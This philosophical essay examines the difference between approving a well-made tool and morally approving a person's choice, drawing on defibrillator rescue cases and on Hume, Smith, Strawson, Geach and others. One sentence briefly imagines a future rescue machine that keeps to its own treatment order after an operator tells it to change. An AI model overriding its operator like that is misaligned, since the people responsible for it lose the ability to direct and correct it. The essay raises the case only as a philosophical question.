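# Approving a well-made tool and morally approving a deliberate choice: intention, ends and the scope of moral appraisal

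## Approving a tool and approving a person: the basic terms

Someone who calls a knife good usually means that it cuts well. This is approval of fitness, a favourable judgement that something serves its function. Someone who praises a neighbour for sitting up all night with a sick child is expressing moral approval, a favourable judgement of an agent for their actions, choices or character. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over what separates the two. The answer bears on what a person can deserve praise or blame for, and on whether a machine could ever deserve either.

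An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a useful example because people are glad of what it does, and it does much of this without human help. It is a portable device for people whose hearts have suddenly stopped pumping. It analyses the heart's rhythm, determines whether the person needs a shock, and if so helps to deliver one. The US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* describes two designs. A semi-automated AED prompts the user to press a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automated one delivers it without any action by the user. Airports, schools and offices keep models that a layperson with minimal training can operate.

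### Five cases

1. The working device. An AED detects a rhythm that calls for a shock, delivers the shock, and the heart beats normally again.
2. The willing bystander. A woman sees a stranger collapse in an airport. She weighs the risk of doing something wrong against the minutes an ambulance would take, fetches the AED and saves him, for his sake.
3. The paid bystander. A man in the same position does exactly what she did, but only because the airport pays a reward for every life saved. Without the reward he would have walked on.
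4. The accident. Someone has attached the pads of a fully automated AED to a collapsed traveller and run for help without turning it on. Another passenger, swinging a bag off his shoulder, knocks the switch. The device does the rest and the traveller lives.
5. The choosing machine. A future rescue machine reaches several people in cardiac arrest, can treat only one at a time, and settles the order itself.

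Only the last of these needs technology beyond an ordinary AED, which determines whether to shock the person wearing the pads regardless of who that person is.

### Artefacts, ends and intentions

An AED (automated external defibrillator) is an artefact. On the standard philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry traces to Aristotle, an artefact is something that a maker intentionally produced, by modifying some material, for a purpose. A stone that a rescuer grabs to smash open a locked AED cabinet is not an artefact, because nobody has modified it. Some cases are unclear, such as a shell that somebody washes and uses as a paperweight, but defibrillators are not among them.

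The definition concerns where a thing comes from and doesn't limit what it can do. So the choosing machine is certainly an artefact, but this leaves open whether it is an instrument (a thing that serves others' ends and has no responsibility of its own) or a moral agent (a being whose acts can be right or wrong and who can properly be praised or blamed for them).

An artefact's function is what it is for, which its makers or users decide. An AED with a flat battery still has the function of restoring a heartbeat, so people call it broken when it can't do so, but they don't call a chair broken because it can't restart a heart. Official approval of an AED is almost purely approval of its fitness. The FDA grants it when there is enough scientific evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. An AED can still work without this approval, which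 is why the agency advises owners of unapproved AEDs to keep them available for emergencies until they can get approved ones. Similarly, people sometimes deserve approval that nobody has given them.

Actions have ends, as distinct from the functions of artefacts. An end is what an agent acts for, and the means are what the agent does to reach it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gave health as the end of medicine and a vessel as the end of shipbuilding. Ends usually come in chains. The willing bystander attaches the pads to get a reading, wants the reading so that the stranger receives the right treatment, and wants the treatment so that he will live, which is where her chain stops. The paid bystander's chain has one more link, since he wants the stranger to live so that he himself can collect the money.

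The paid bystander did intend to save the stranger. To intend a result is to act in order to bring it about, even if the agent wants it only as a means to something else. If the stranger dies, the paid bystander's plan has failed. An agent can also foresee a result without intending it. The willing bystander may know that she is going to miss her flight, but if the flight is late and she catches it, nothing she was attempting has failed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tailor produces scraps of cloth whenever he makes a coat, and the scraps are a by-product of what he intends, not part of it.

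So both bystanders intend the stranger's survival but have different final ends. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill drew roughly the same distinction between "intention", what the agent wills to do, and "motive", the feeling that makes the agent will it. In his terms, the two bystanders share an intention but have different motives.

The passenger who knocks the switch neither intends nor foresees the rescue. Aristotle mentions a man who let off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, as an example of acting through ignorance of what one is doing. On his account, someone who acts through ignorance has acted involuntarily if they regret the result, but merely "not voluntarily" if they feel no regret. The passenger is presumably delighted by the rescue, and so has acted "not voluntarily".

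The Roman Stoic Seneca, in *On Benefits*, would have said that the traveller owes him nothing. Seneca describes a man who tried to kill a tyrant but instead cut open a tumour that surgeons had been afraid to touch. The tyrant recovered but owed the man no gratitude, because the good came by chance from someone who meant harm. Seneca also describes a lion he had seen in the amphitheatre, which recognised its former keeper and protected him from the other animals. He argues that the lion saved the man's life but conferred no benefit, because it did not intend to help.

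The swordsman is an easy case, but the lion is harder. The lion picked out a man it knew and kept the other animals off him, which looks much more like acting to protect someone than a badly aimed sword does. Seneca asserts without argument that the lion had no such intention. Anyone inclined to class the choosing machine with the ordinary AED faces the same difficulty. The machine would also be selecting whom to help, so they need an argument that such selection falls short of intention.

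A person can intend something without deliberately choosing it. A traveller who dashes for the AED on impulse intends to save the stranger. The willing bystander also makes a deliberate choice (Aristotle's *prohairesis*), because she settles on the rescue after weighing reasons for and against it. It is an open question whether the choosing machine would do anything similar, and ordinary verbs such as "decide" don't help answer it. The FDA says that AEDs help rescuers determine whether a shock is needed, and that fully automated models deliver the shock when their software commands it. Many people would call that deciding, but the word doesn't show whether the device weighs reasons.

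### Four objects of moral appraisal

Moral appraisal is broader than moral approval because it includes every moral judgement, whether of an outcome, an act, the credit or blame an agent earns for the act, or the agent's character. The same rescue can rate well on one of these and poorly on another. The entries below follow common opinion, and philosophers dispute several of them.

| Case | Outcome | Act | Agent's credit | Character |
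|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working device | Good | No act of its own | None | None to judge |
| Willing bystander | Good | Right | Full | Some evidence of a good one |
| Paid bystander | Good | Right | Little or none | Some evidence of a poor one |
| Accident | Good | No act of rescue | None | No evidence either way |
| Choosing machine | Depends on the order | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The first four outcomes are equally good because in each, someone is alive who would otherwise be dead. Being glad of this is itself a moral appraisal, but it doesn't involve morally approving of anybody. So a witness to the accident can be overjoyed and still see nothing to praise in the passenger.

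The most disputed entry counts the paid bystander's act as right. It follows *Utilitarianism*, where Mill holds that saving someone from drowning is morally right whether the rescuer acts from duty or in the hope of payment. On his view, the motive matters greatly to the worth of the agent but does not affect the morality of the action. Philosophers who think that an agent's reasons partly determine what the act is would fill in that entry differently. The next column is less disputed, because philosophers generally agree that moral worth, the credit an agent earns for a right act, depends on why the agent did it.

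Credit and character are harder to keep apart, because people often infer one from the other. Credit attaches to a single act, whereas character is a settled disposition, so a lifelong miser who once acts purely for a stranger's sake might deserve full credit for it. Mill warned that a right action does not necessarily indicate a virtuous character, and that blameable actions often proceed from qualities that deserve praise. He still thought that good actions are the best proof of a good character over the long run. The last column of the table is worded cautiously partly because one afternoon in an airport is little evidence of someone's character.

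Suppose the willing bystander does everything correctly and the stranger dies anyway. Bad luck has made the outcome worse, but she acted as rightly, and has earned as much credit, as if the stranger had lived. David Hume, in *Why Utility pleases*, compared character to a peach tree. One tree is better than another because it bears more or better fruit, and it would merit the same praise if snails had eaten the peaches before they ripened. He argued that when people make general moral judgements, they consider the tendency of a character and set aside its accidental consequences. He admitted that feelings are slower to adjust, and that people can't help having a warmer regard for the person whose virtue turns out to be useful.

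### What makes one approval moral

Hume's tree also shows that resistance to luck can't be what makes an approval moral, because approval of fitness survives bad luck just as moral approval does. For example, an AED is no worse as a device when the patient it is attached to is past saving.

Usefulness alone doesn't seem to distinguish the two kinds of approval either. Hume thought daily observation plainly shows that we approve of what is useful, and he noted that useful always means useful to somebody. The AED and the willing bystander are both useful to the man on the floor. If moral approval depended only on usefulness, an AED that had saved nine people would have a better claim to it than a woman who had saved one. Hardly anyone believes that, and Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, thought it impossible that people should praise a man for the same reason that they commend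 a chest of drawers. Both judgements are favourable and both may rest on usefulness, so the question is what makes one of them moral.

One answer is that approving of a person is a different feeling from approving of a thing. Another is that the difference lies in who supplies the end, since people give the AED its purpose, while the bystander has made the stranger's survival her own end. A third possibility is that the difference lies in deliberate choice, which an ordinary AED never makes. The deflationary answer is that the two approvals do not differ deeply, and that people rank one another as better or worse much as they rank tools, without thereby holding anyone responsible.

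These answers can overlap. For instance, someone might hold that the feelings differ because the bystander chose and the AED did not. Whichever answer is right, there is a separate dispute about whether a bad intention makes the act itself wrong or only reduces the credit the agent deserves.

The answers are also different kinds of claim, so they need different kinds of evidence. Introspection and conceptual analysis bear on what moral approval is. If admiring a well-designed AED feels different from admiring the willing bystander, that supports the first answer, but only weakly, because the difference might come from a belief about which of them made a choice. Conceptual analysis concerns what it makes sense to say, such as whether "the AED was generous" is false or merely a figure of speech. Thought experiments help by changing one feature at a time. The two bystanders make the same movements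 with the same result, so if a reader thinks better of the woman, the reason has to be her end. That is a considered verdict, but other readers may not share it.

Controlled experiments can show whether people morally praise or blame tools. A researcher can describe an airport rescue to several hundred people, vary whether a person or a machine makes the rescue, and measure how much praise each receives. The result is a fact about how people judge. If most participants blamed a defibrillator for its flat battery, that would be a striking finding about them, but it wouldn't make the defibrillator guilty.

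Observing a machine shows what it does. Engineers could watch the choosing machine for a year and establish that it always treats the youngest patient first, or that it keeps to its own order of treatment after an operator tells it to change. These findings would matter a great deal to anyone who ties moral approval to having ends of one's own. Someone who thinks the difference between approving a tool and approving a person lies in the spectator's feelings would care about them only to the extent that they changed how people felt.

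## Hume, Smith and the feeling of approval

Hume is the best-known defender of the view that moral approval feels different from approval of fitness. He held that people approve of justice, generosity and most other virtues largely because these qualities are useful. Since many useful things are not virtuous, he needed the difference in feeling to distinguish moral approval from approval of mere usefulness.

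The difficulty comes from Hume's account of how usefulness pleases. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he explained it by sympathy, the passing of feelings from one person to another. Someone who watches a surgical team lay out the bandages and heat the irons feels terror before the operation has begun. Pleasure also passes between people, so a convenient house, a fertile field or a fast ship pleases people who will never own it, because they share in imagination the owner's satisfaction. They likewise take pleasure in a generous character that will never benefit them, by sharing the satisfaction of the people it does benefit.

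The useful thing in this process need not be a person. An onlooker notices that an AED tends to save lives, imagines the relief of the people it saves, shares that relief, and is pleased. If virtue is whatever produces this pleasure, the AED has it. Hume himself made the comparison between useful objects and people. He opened his discussion of utility in the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) with a ship, which looks better to a sailor with a wide, swelling prow than with a geometrically regular one. He went on to a building whose doors would offend the eye if they were exact squares, because a square doesn't fit the human figure. In the next sentence he turned to a man whose habits harm society, and said it was no wonder that people detest him.

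### The oak and the sapling

Hume first used inanimate objects to argue against the rationalist philosophers of his time, who held that reason perceives right and wrong as relations between things, somewhat as it perceives that seven is greater than five. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a chapter of the third book of the *Treatise* (1740), he gave the example of an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relation to the victim, since in both cases one thing brought another into existence and the second destroyed the first. If that relation made parricide wicked, the sapling would be wicked too.

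Hume anticipated the objection that the murderer chose to kill and the sapling did not, and answered that "'tis not sufficient to reply, that a choice or will is wanting." A will causes the murder and the laws of matter cause the death of the oak, he argued, but different causes can produce the same relation. A rationalist who finds wickedness in the relation alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases by their causes.

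Hume gave a similar answer about incest, which people condemn in humans but not in animals. He argued that the difference can't be that animals lack the reason to see that it is wrong, because the wrongness would have to exist before anyone could see it, and so it would exist in the animals' case as well.

The argument works well against anyone who accepts Hume's list of the relations that reason can demonstrate: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity and number. It works less well against someone who counts intention as a relation, since a child plotting a parent's death has that parent in mind, whereas the sapling has nothing in mind. Hume challenged his opponents to find a relation that holds only between a mind and things outside it. He doubted that they could, but aiming at someone's death looks like a reasonable candidate.

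Hume's sapling example shows that one kind of rationalist isn't entitled to appeal to choice, not that choice is irrelevant to morality. Whether Hume himself needed choice is a separate question, and he first had to deal with much the same objection to his own theory.

### Wine, music and love

Hume raised that objection himself in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, the next chapter of the *Treatise*. If pleasure and pain determine what is virtuous and vicious, then any object might become morally good, provided it pleases someone. He answered that "pleasure" covers sensations that only distantly resemble one another. Good music and good wine both please, and their goodness consists only in pleasing, yet nobody calls the wine harmonious or praises the music's flavour. The satisfaction people take in a character likewise differs from the satisfaction they take in an object, so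 they ascribe virtue only to the character.

Hume also excluded some pleasures that people do cause. A feeling counts as moral only when it comes from considering someone's character in general, apart from one's own interests. A listener with a good ear and some self-control can admit that an enemy sings well, though it is hard, and the same self-control lets us esteem an enemy's good qualities. The saved traveller's relief is therefore not yet moral approval of the willing bystander. But this restriction doesn't exclude the AED, because people who will never need one can still take a disinterested pleasure in how well it works. Excluding it depends on the claim that this pleasure differs in kind from moral approval.

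The comparison with wine and music supports that claim less than it seems to. Wine isn't harmonious because harmony is a relation between sounds, and wine makes none. The two pleasures differ because the drinker and the listener perceive different things. But on Hume's account, an onlooker perceives the same thing in the AED and the bystander, a tendency to do people good, and responds to it through the same sympathy, so one would expect the pleasures to be alike.

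Hume thought his second answer marked a more considerable difference. It draws on four passions analysed earlier in the *Treatise*: pride and humility, which are directed at oneself, and love and hatred, which are directed at others. These passions arise when something pleasant or painful is connected with that person. Virtue and vice always belong to somebody, so they always produce one of the four. Inanimate objects often have no connection with anyone we care about, so they need not produce any of them.

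This explains why we don't love an AED in the way we love a friend, since on Hume's theory the object of love has to be a person. But the four passions don't separate moral approval, such as approval of someone's generosity, from other favourable feelings about people. Later in the same book, Hume traced our esteem for broad shoulders, good health and riches to the same principles, including the pleasure we get from looking at a rich man's house.

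The *Enquiry* contains a shorter and better-known answer, in a note to the passage about ships and buildings. Hume wrote that an object may be as useful as a man without deserving to be called virtuous, because the two excite very different sentiments, and only the sentiment for the man includes affection and esteem. Similarly, an object may have as fine a colour and as good proportions as a human figure, but nobody falls in love with it. He held that "thinking rational beings" are by nature the only proper objects of many feelings, and that the same qualities in an insensible thing will not excite them. He attributed talk of the "virtues" of herbs and minerals to the caprice of language. He allowed that we feel a kind of approbation for useful objects, but thought it too weak and too different from what we feel for a good magistrate to share the same name.

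The point about weakness is doubtful. A woman whose life was saved by a defibrillator may feel more warmly about it than about any magistrate she has heard of. The word "proper" is also ambiguous. It might mean that only thinking beings do excite these feelings, or that only they merit them. Hume's evidence concerns which feelings objects in fact excite, and on that reading drivers who swear at their cars are minor counterexamples. If he meant that these drivers are making a mistake, he needed to say what the mistake is.

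### Smith's chest of drawers

Smith, who was Hume's friend, published his criticism in 1759, describing Hume as an ingenious and agreeable philosopher. His first objection, in the remark about the chest of drawers, was that approving of virtue can't be the same kind of sentiment as approving of furniture or a convenient building, and that there must be some further reason for praising a man. His second was that usefulness is seldom what first wins our approval, which always includes a sense of propriety.

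Smith makes two complaints in his remark about the chest of drawers, one about feelings and one about reasons. The complaint about feelings is unfair, because Hume had written in 1740 that a convenient house and a virtuous character don't cause the same feeling of approval, and he repeated the point in the *Enquiry* eight years before Smith's book appeared. A reader who knew only Smith's version would think Hume had never noticed the difference.

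The complaint about reasons is much stronger. In the same sentence where he distinguished the two feelings, Hume added that both may come from sympathy and an idea of usefulness. He then admitted that "there is something very inexplicable in this variation of our feelings." He didn't trace all approval to usefulness. Great tenderness moves us to tears before we have thought about anyone's advantage, and he took this as proof that such approval has another origin. But that exception doesn't help with justice, which on his account we approve of only because it tends to the public good, and a sound chest of drawers also contributes a little to the public good.

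So Hume reported the difference in feeling and left it unexplained. In his defence, every inquiry into causes has to stop somewhere, as he observed when he declined to ask why human beings have fellow-feeling, and he thought that all our passions vary with their objects in this way. But he also called it absurd to suppose that nature gave us a separate instinct for each of our duties, because nature produces its variety from a few principles. By that stricter standard, if the same cause makes us feel warmly about people and coolly about houses, we ought at least to look for a further principle. An obvious place to look is the bystander's desire for the stranger to live, which the AED did not have.

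### Propriety before usefulness

Smith's second objection supplies a principle of this sort. He used "propriety" to mean the fit between an agent's feelings and the situation that prompts them. A spectator judges this fit by imagining being in the agent's place, and approves if the imagined feelings match the agent's. Any thought of usefulness comes later and makes the approval livelier.

Smith illustrated this with several qualities that a defender of utility might claim. People admired the reasoning of great mathematicians because it was right and accurate, and they said little about its uses until those with no taste for the subject began calling it useless. Self-command is useful to whoever has it, but Smith thought we admire it because it shows a person treating his own life as a spectator sees it. To a spectator, someone else's pleasure next year matters as much as their pleasure today,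 so a man who gives up a smaller pleasure now for a larger one later is acting on the spectator's view. Smith also gave the example of a soldier who dies to save his officer. Other people value the soldier's life far less than the officer's, while the soldier himself values it greatly. Smith thought we admire the unexpected greatness of his acting on their view instead of his own.

Smith conceded that every quality people approve of as a virtue is useful or agreeable to someone. No list of virtues can therefore settle his dispute with Hume, because both would draw up much the same list. They disagreed about what comes first in the mind of the person approving, and Smith had to rely on his readers' recollection of particular cases. He thought philosophers go wrong because, when they think about "humanity" or "cruelty" in the abstract, they lose sight of any particular agent's motives and see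 only the good or bad effects. This explanation is plausible, though a follower of Hume could consult the same recollections and report something else.

Smith's better argument is that he could explain what Hume called inexplicable. A chest of drawers has no motives for a spectator to share, but she can imagine herself in the willing bystander's place, feel alarm at the stranger's collapse, and find that she too would have wanted to run for the AED. The paid bystander is a harder case. Smith admired people who work steadily for a fortune, so the man's desire for money is not in itself improper. But most spectators can't share the indifference he feels toward a dying stranger until he remembers the reward.

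Smith accepted that people can approve of a character as they approve of a machine. He thought that someone who had grown up entirely alone could approve of himself only in this way. Such a person might take the same satisfaction in his own prudence as in a well-designed machine, and feel the same distaste for his rashness as for a clumsy one. He would not feel ashamed or deserving of reward, because these feelings depend on the idea of another person judging him.

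### Anger at a stone

Deserving a reward is a matter of what Smith called merit, and he traced our judgements of merit to gratitude and resentment. He noted that we feel both even towards objects. We are angry for a moment at a stone that hurts us, and a child will beat it, a dog will bark at it and a hot-tempered man may curse it. A little reflection usually corrects this, but if an object had accidentally killed a friend, we would take pleasure in burning it and might feel that leaving it alone was slightly inhuman. We also feel gratitude towards objects that help us, so it would seem unnatural to us if a sailor who got ashore on a plank from a wreck promptly put the plank on the fire.

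Smith therefore granted what Hume's note seems to deny, that lifeless things excite some of the feelings we have about people. He held only that they are not complete and proper objects of those feelings. Smith laid down three conditions for being one:

1. It must cause pleasure, in the case of gratitude, or pain, in the case of resentment.
2. It must be able to feel pleasure and pain itself.
3. It must have acted from design, and the design must be one that the grateful person approves of or the resentful person disapproves of.

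Smith required that the object of gratitude or resentment be able to feel because of what grateful and resentful people want. The requirement may seem odd, since the stranger on the airport floor hardly cares what his rescuer feels. But a grateful person wants to please the benefactor, and wants the benefactor to know that the reward is for that past kindness. A resentful person wants the offender to suffer, to know why, and to repent. None of this is possible with a stone. Animals are more suitable objects because they can at least feel what we do to them. Smith expected readers to be shocked by an officer who rode his horse across an arm of the sea and then stabbed it so that it could never carry anyone else on a similar adventure. But a horse can't understand what it is being rewarded for, so gratitude toward it can't be fully satisfied.

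The working AED meets only the condition of causing pleasure. The man it saved may keep it on a shelf for the rest of his life, as the sailor would keep his plank, but he cannot please it. If another AED fails because of a flat battery and the patient dies, the family may well want to smash it, but on reflection they are more likely to ask who should have changed the battery.

The willing bystander meets all three conditions. The paid bystander did good, can feel, and acted from design, but the traveller can't wholly approve of the design. Smith held that gratitude always diminishes when we can't enter into a benefactor's motives, however great the service. He didn't say it vanishes, and a traveller who learned about the reward would probably still feel he owed the paid bystander something.

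In the accident, the passenger who knocked the switch had no intention of helping anyone. Smith wrote that a "shadow of merit" falls on someone whose actions do great good without any laudable intention, so the traveller might insist on buying him dinner. Smith agreed with Seneca that in principle such a man has earned nothing, since only intentions deserve praise, but he wanted to explain why our feelings don't follow this principle. The same irregularity works against the willing bystander if her patient dies, since his family will probably feel less grateful to her.

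The choosing machine causes pleasure too. Whether it acts from design depends on what its selecting amounts to, and whether it can feel depends on whether machines can be conscious. A machine might have designs but no feelings. Smith didn't consider that case, only beings such as the horse, which have feelings but lack the understanding a grateful person looks for. His argument for requiring feeling also leaves the case open, because it shows what would satisfy the grateful person, not what the benefactor deserves. If something without feelings saved a man for the man's sake, thanking it might be frustrating, but it might still deserve credit.

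### Virtues that nobody chose

In *Of natural abilities*, Hume argued that good sense, wit and other talents stand on much the same footing as the moral virtues, because both are qualities of mind that please the people who consider them and win love and esteem. He added that most people are at least as anxious to be thought intelligent as to be thought temperate, and that some are afraid of seeming good-natured in case others take them for fools.

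Hume thought cleverness could earn merit even though nobody chooses to be clever, and he gave three reasons. First, constancy, fortitude and magnanimity are just as involuntary as cleverness, and moralists have always called them virtues. Second, moral distinctions rest on pleasure and pain, and an involuntary quality can please us, as beauty does. Third, being voluntary is not the same as being free, since our actions are more voluntary than our judgements but no freer. He thought the distinction between voluntary and involuntary mattered only in practice. Praise, blame, reward and punishment can change how people behave but can do little to make a fool clever, so legislators and preachers concentrate on behaviour.

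This seems to conflict with a remark in the *Treatise* that virtuous and vicious actions must involve "a certain design and intention". The two are consistent because Hume counted an action as virtuous or vicious only as a sign of some lasting quality of mind. The passenger's swinging bag is not a sign of any such quality. The bystander's rescue is a sign of kindness because she intended it, whether or not she ever chose to be kind. Hume therefore draws the line between things with minds and things without them. An AED is excluded from moral approval because it has no mind, and it would still be excluded if it somehow made choices without one.

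On Hume's account, then, the bystander's quick grasp of the AED's instructions is a virtue in much the same way as her concern for the stranger. That brings approving of a person much closer to approving of a good tool, and close to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's later view that praise is a kind of grading. Animals also have no clear place in the account, because the note in the *Enquiry* contrasts thinking, rational beings with insensible, inanimate ones, and Seneca's lion belongs to neither group.

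### Goodwill and judgement

Fifteen years before the third book of the *Treatise*, the Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson gave a more definite reason for treating people and things differently. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), he argued that if we valued everything for its advantages, we would feel much the same about a fruitful field or a comfortable house as about a generous friend. We don't, because inanimate things may suit our purposes but have "no Intention of Good" towards us, while a friend studies our interests and takes pleasure in our happiness.

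Hutcheson supported this with pairs of cases in which the benefit or harm is the same. If two men do us an equal service, one out of love for us and the other from self-interest or because he was forced to, we feel quite differently about them. A falling tile and a neighbour's blow may do equal damage, but only the blow makes us indignant. He added that an action that does no harm can provoke the fiercest anger if it shows contempt or impotent hatred.

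Hutcheson's opponents traced all approval to self-interest, a theory Hume rejected as firmly as Hutcheson did. The example of the fruitful field therefore doesn't by itself count against Hume. The example of the two men is harder for him to answer. He could say that the one who acts from love has the more useful character, because he would help even when it didn't pay. But suppose the airport always pays its reward, so that the paid bystander there is as dependable as the willing one. Most people would still think better of the woman who helps willingly. Hume could reply with his point that tenderness moves us directly, before any thought of advantage. That is a fair answer, but it credits her kindness rather than its usefulness, which is roughly what Hutcheson had been saying.

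Like Hume, Hutcheson didn't require choice for moral approval, since people can have kind affections they never chose. He still treated approval as the work of a sense, which perceives the beauty of those affections. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Morals*, part of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), argued that this leaves out the real judgement that moral approval implies.

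Reid compared saying that a man did well and worthily with saying that his conduct gave the speaker a very agreeable feeling. A friend who knows the man's conduct equally well can disagree with the first remark without giving offence, because it is about the man. Denying the second calls the speaker a liar, because it is about the speaker's own feeling. If approval were only a feeling, the two remarks would have to mean the same thing. Reid accepted that approval includes feeling and esteem for the agent, but held that both depend on a judgement about what the agent did. On this view, our warmth towards the willing bystander results from the difference between her and the AED, and can't be what the difference consists in.

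Hume had a better answer to this than Reid's example suggests. He said that people's feelings vary with their distance and interests, so in conversation they correct for this and speak from a more general standpoint, just as they don't call an object small just because it is far away. On his view, calling someone virtuous therefore does more than report a passing sensation, and two people can disagree about how a character looks from that standpoint without either of them lying.

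Reid also made an argument that is harder to answer, that if approval rests only on how people happen to feel, a change in our constitution could turn vice into virtue. Hume said that thinking beings are the proper objects of esteem "by the original constitution of nature". If nature had made us feel about furniture as we now feel about our friends, it is hard to see what mistake he could say we were making. He might reply that the meaning of our word "virtue" depends on our feelings, and that creatures with different feelings would mean something else by it. Anyone who thinks those creatures would be wrong about the furniture agrees with Reid.

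### Strawson on the quality of a will

Peter Strawson, in his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), described what such a mistake would be. He argued that what he called reactive attitudes, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings, respond to the good or ill will that other people show us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, he pointed out, it may hurt as much as if they do it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I won't resent the accident.

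Smith wrote that what chiefly enrages us about someone who injures us is "the little account which he seems to make of us", and that this often provokes us more than the harm itself. Strawson later generalized the point and used it to distinguish the participant attitude from the objective attitude. In the participant attitude, we deal with someone as a person whose regard for us matters and whom we can thank or resent. In the objective attitude, we see them as someone to manage, treat or train. We can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love toward them, but not gratitude or resentment.

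Excuses such as "He didn't realise" or "somebody pushed him" tell us that an injury didn't express ill will, but we still regard the man as someone we could resent on another occasion. Learning that he is severely deranged leads us to doubt whether resentment towards him is appropriate at all. The passenger who knocked the switch is like the man who was pushed. He showed the traveller no goodwill on this occasion, but he is capable of it, whereas an AED can't show anyone goodwill or ill will.

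Strawson's account supplies the reason that Hume left out. Hume supposed that an onlooker responds to the same thing in a useful object and a useful person, and was puzzled that the feelings differed. For Strawson, gratitude is a response to the goodwill behind a benefit as well as to the benefit itself. The AED has no goodwill, so it is not surprising that we feel differently about it. The account extends to people with nothing at stake, because Strawson treated moral indignation as resentment felt on someone else's behalf. Moral approval can similarly be a counterpart of gratitude felt on someone else's behalf, which fits Hume's requirement that we set our own interests aside.

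Strawson's account fits some of Hume's virtues better than others. A mathematician's brilliance shows no goodwill to anyone, yet we are not mistaken to admire it. On Strawson's account we can still call such talents excellent, but we have a reason not to be grateful for them as we are for kindness. Strawson did not try to justify the reactive attitudes from outside, because he thought human beings are so committed to them that the demand for a general justification is misplaced. Like Hume, he stopped there at a fact about human nature, though he had first explained why the attitudes fit people and not planks.

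Strawson also observed that we can take the objective attitude towards ordinary people, out of curiosity or as a relief from the strains of involvement. The airport's safety officer, reviewing the footage of the rescue, might note that the woman was quick and calm and that someone like her would be useful near every gate. This is approval of fitness, much like a sailor's approval of a well-shaped prow. The traveller who writes to thank her is responding instead to the fact that she cared whether he lived.

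## What makes a tool good, and where its purpose comes from

The airport's safety officer has a job in mind and is judging how well the willing bystander would do it. People judge knives and defibrillators the same way. They may feel some of the pleasure Hume described, but the judgement doesn't depend on it, since anyone who knows what a knife is for can work out what a good one is like.

Plato set out this idea in the first book of the *Republic*. Socrates remarks that someone could cut a vine shoot with a dagger or a carving knife, but that nothing would work as well as a knife made for pruning. He concludes that a thing's function is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else, and that its virtue is whatever enables it to perform that function well. He then argues that the soul's function is to deliberate, rule and live, and that its virtue is justice, so a just person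 will live well. This extension to people is much less convincing than the example. A pruning knife is clearly for pruning, because somebody made it for that, but it is far from obvious that the soul is for anything. Socrates also assumes most of what he needs to prove, because he takes it from earlier in the conversation that justice is the soul's virtue.

Aristotle tried to identify the function of a human being in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Carpenters and shoemakers have functions, as do eyes, hands and feet, and he thought it would be strange if a human being had none. He looked for this function in what is peculiar to human life. He ruled out growth and nutrition, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. That left the activity of the soul that involves reason. On his account, a good human being performs this activity well, just as a good lyre player plays the lyre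 well.

A carpenter has a function because other people want tables, and an eye has one because of what it does for the animal, but neither fact shows that a whole human being has a function. Nor is an activity good just because only human beings do it, since as far as anyone knows only human beings cheat at cards. Aristotle's defenders reply that *ergon*, the Greek word translated as "function", can mean a thing's characteristic activity, whether or not anybody intended it. On that reading Aristotle isn't treating people as tools, but he still has to explain why doing the characteristic activity well makes someone a good person.

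### Good knives and good burglars

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach argued that the connection between goodness and kinds of thing is a matter of logic. He called an adjective predicative if the phrase containing it splits into two separate statements. "That is a red car" splits into "that is a car" and "that is red". Someone who sees only a red shape in the distance can learn from a keen-sighted but colour-blind friend that it is a car, and conclude that it is a red car. "Big" doesn't work this way, because a big flea is not a big animal. Geach called such adjectives attributive, and held that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, so "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so". On this view, nobody can discover that something is a good car by finding out separately that it is good and that it is a car.

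The qualities that make a knife good are unlike those that make a stomach good, but Geach denied that this makes "good" ambiguous. He compared it to "the square of", which has one meaning and gives every number a definite square, even though no single multiplier turns every number into its square. If he is right, people use "good" in the same sense of an AED and of the willing bystander, and any difference between the two approvals must come from what makes something good of each kind.

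The philosophers Geach called the Oxford Moralists, of whom R. M. Hare was the best known, held that "good" serves mainly to commend. Geach answered that he could call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without commending him. A commando leader might recruit a man because of such a description, but that situation is too unusual to give the phrase its basic meaning.

Hare replied in 1957 that Geach's account works only for functional words, which are nouns that nobody fully understands without knowing what the thing is for, such as Geach's own example "hygrometer". Hare denied that "horse" is a functional word in the way that "screwdriver" is, as the website Moral Apologetics notes in its essay on *Good Roots and Good Wolves*, and he also denied that "man" is one. Two people can agree completely about what a man is and still disagree about which men are good. Hare concluded that the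 speaker has to bring a standard to the phrase "good man", and that doing so involves commending. Geach had already conceded that there is "much more difficulty" in getting from "man" to "good man" than from "knife" to "good knife". Hare's reply therefore does little to weaken Geach's account of good tools, but it leaves Geach without an account of good people.

### Calling something good and choosing it

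Hare thought that even calling a knife good involves a decision. Someone who calls a knife good because it is sharp endorses the principle that sharp knives are good. Hare called this endorsement a "decision of principle", according to Moral Apologetics' essay on his prescriptivism.

In *Goodness and Choice* (1961), Philippa Foot argued that a man can never call things good merely because he is ready to choose them. On her view, a man who prefers knives that crumble on contact with bread, and calls them good knives, hasn't set his own standard for knives, because he doesn't decide what knives are for. She also argued that people can call things good without being ready to choose them. Someone can say that a tree has good roots because they anchor it and draw water from the soil, without being committed to choosing such roots for anything.

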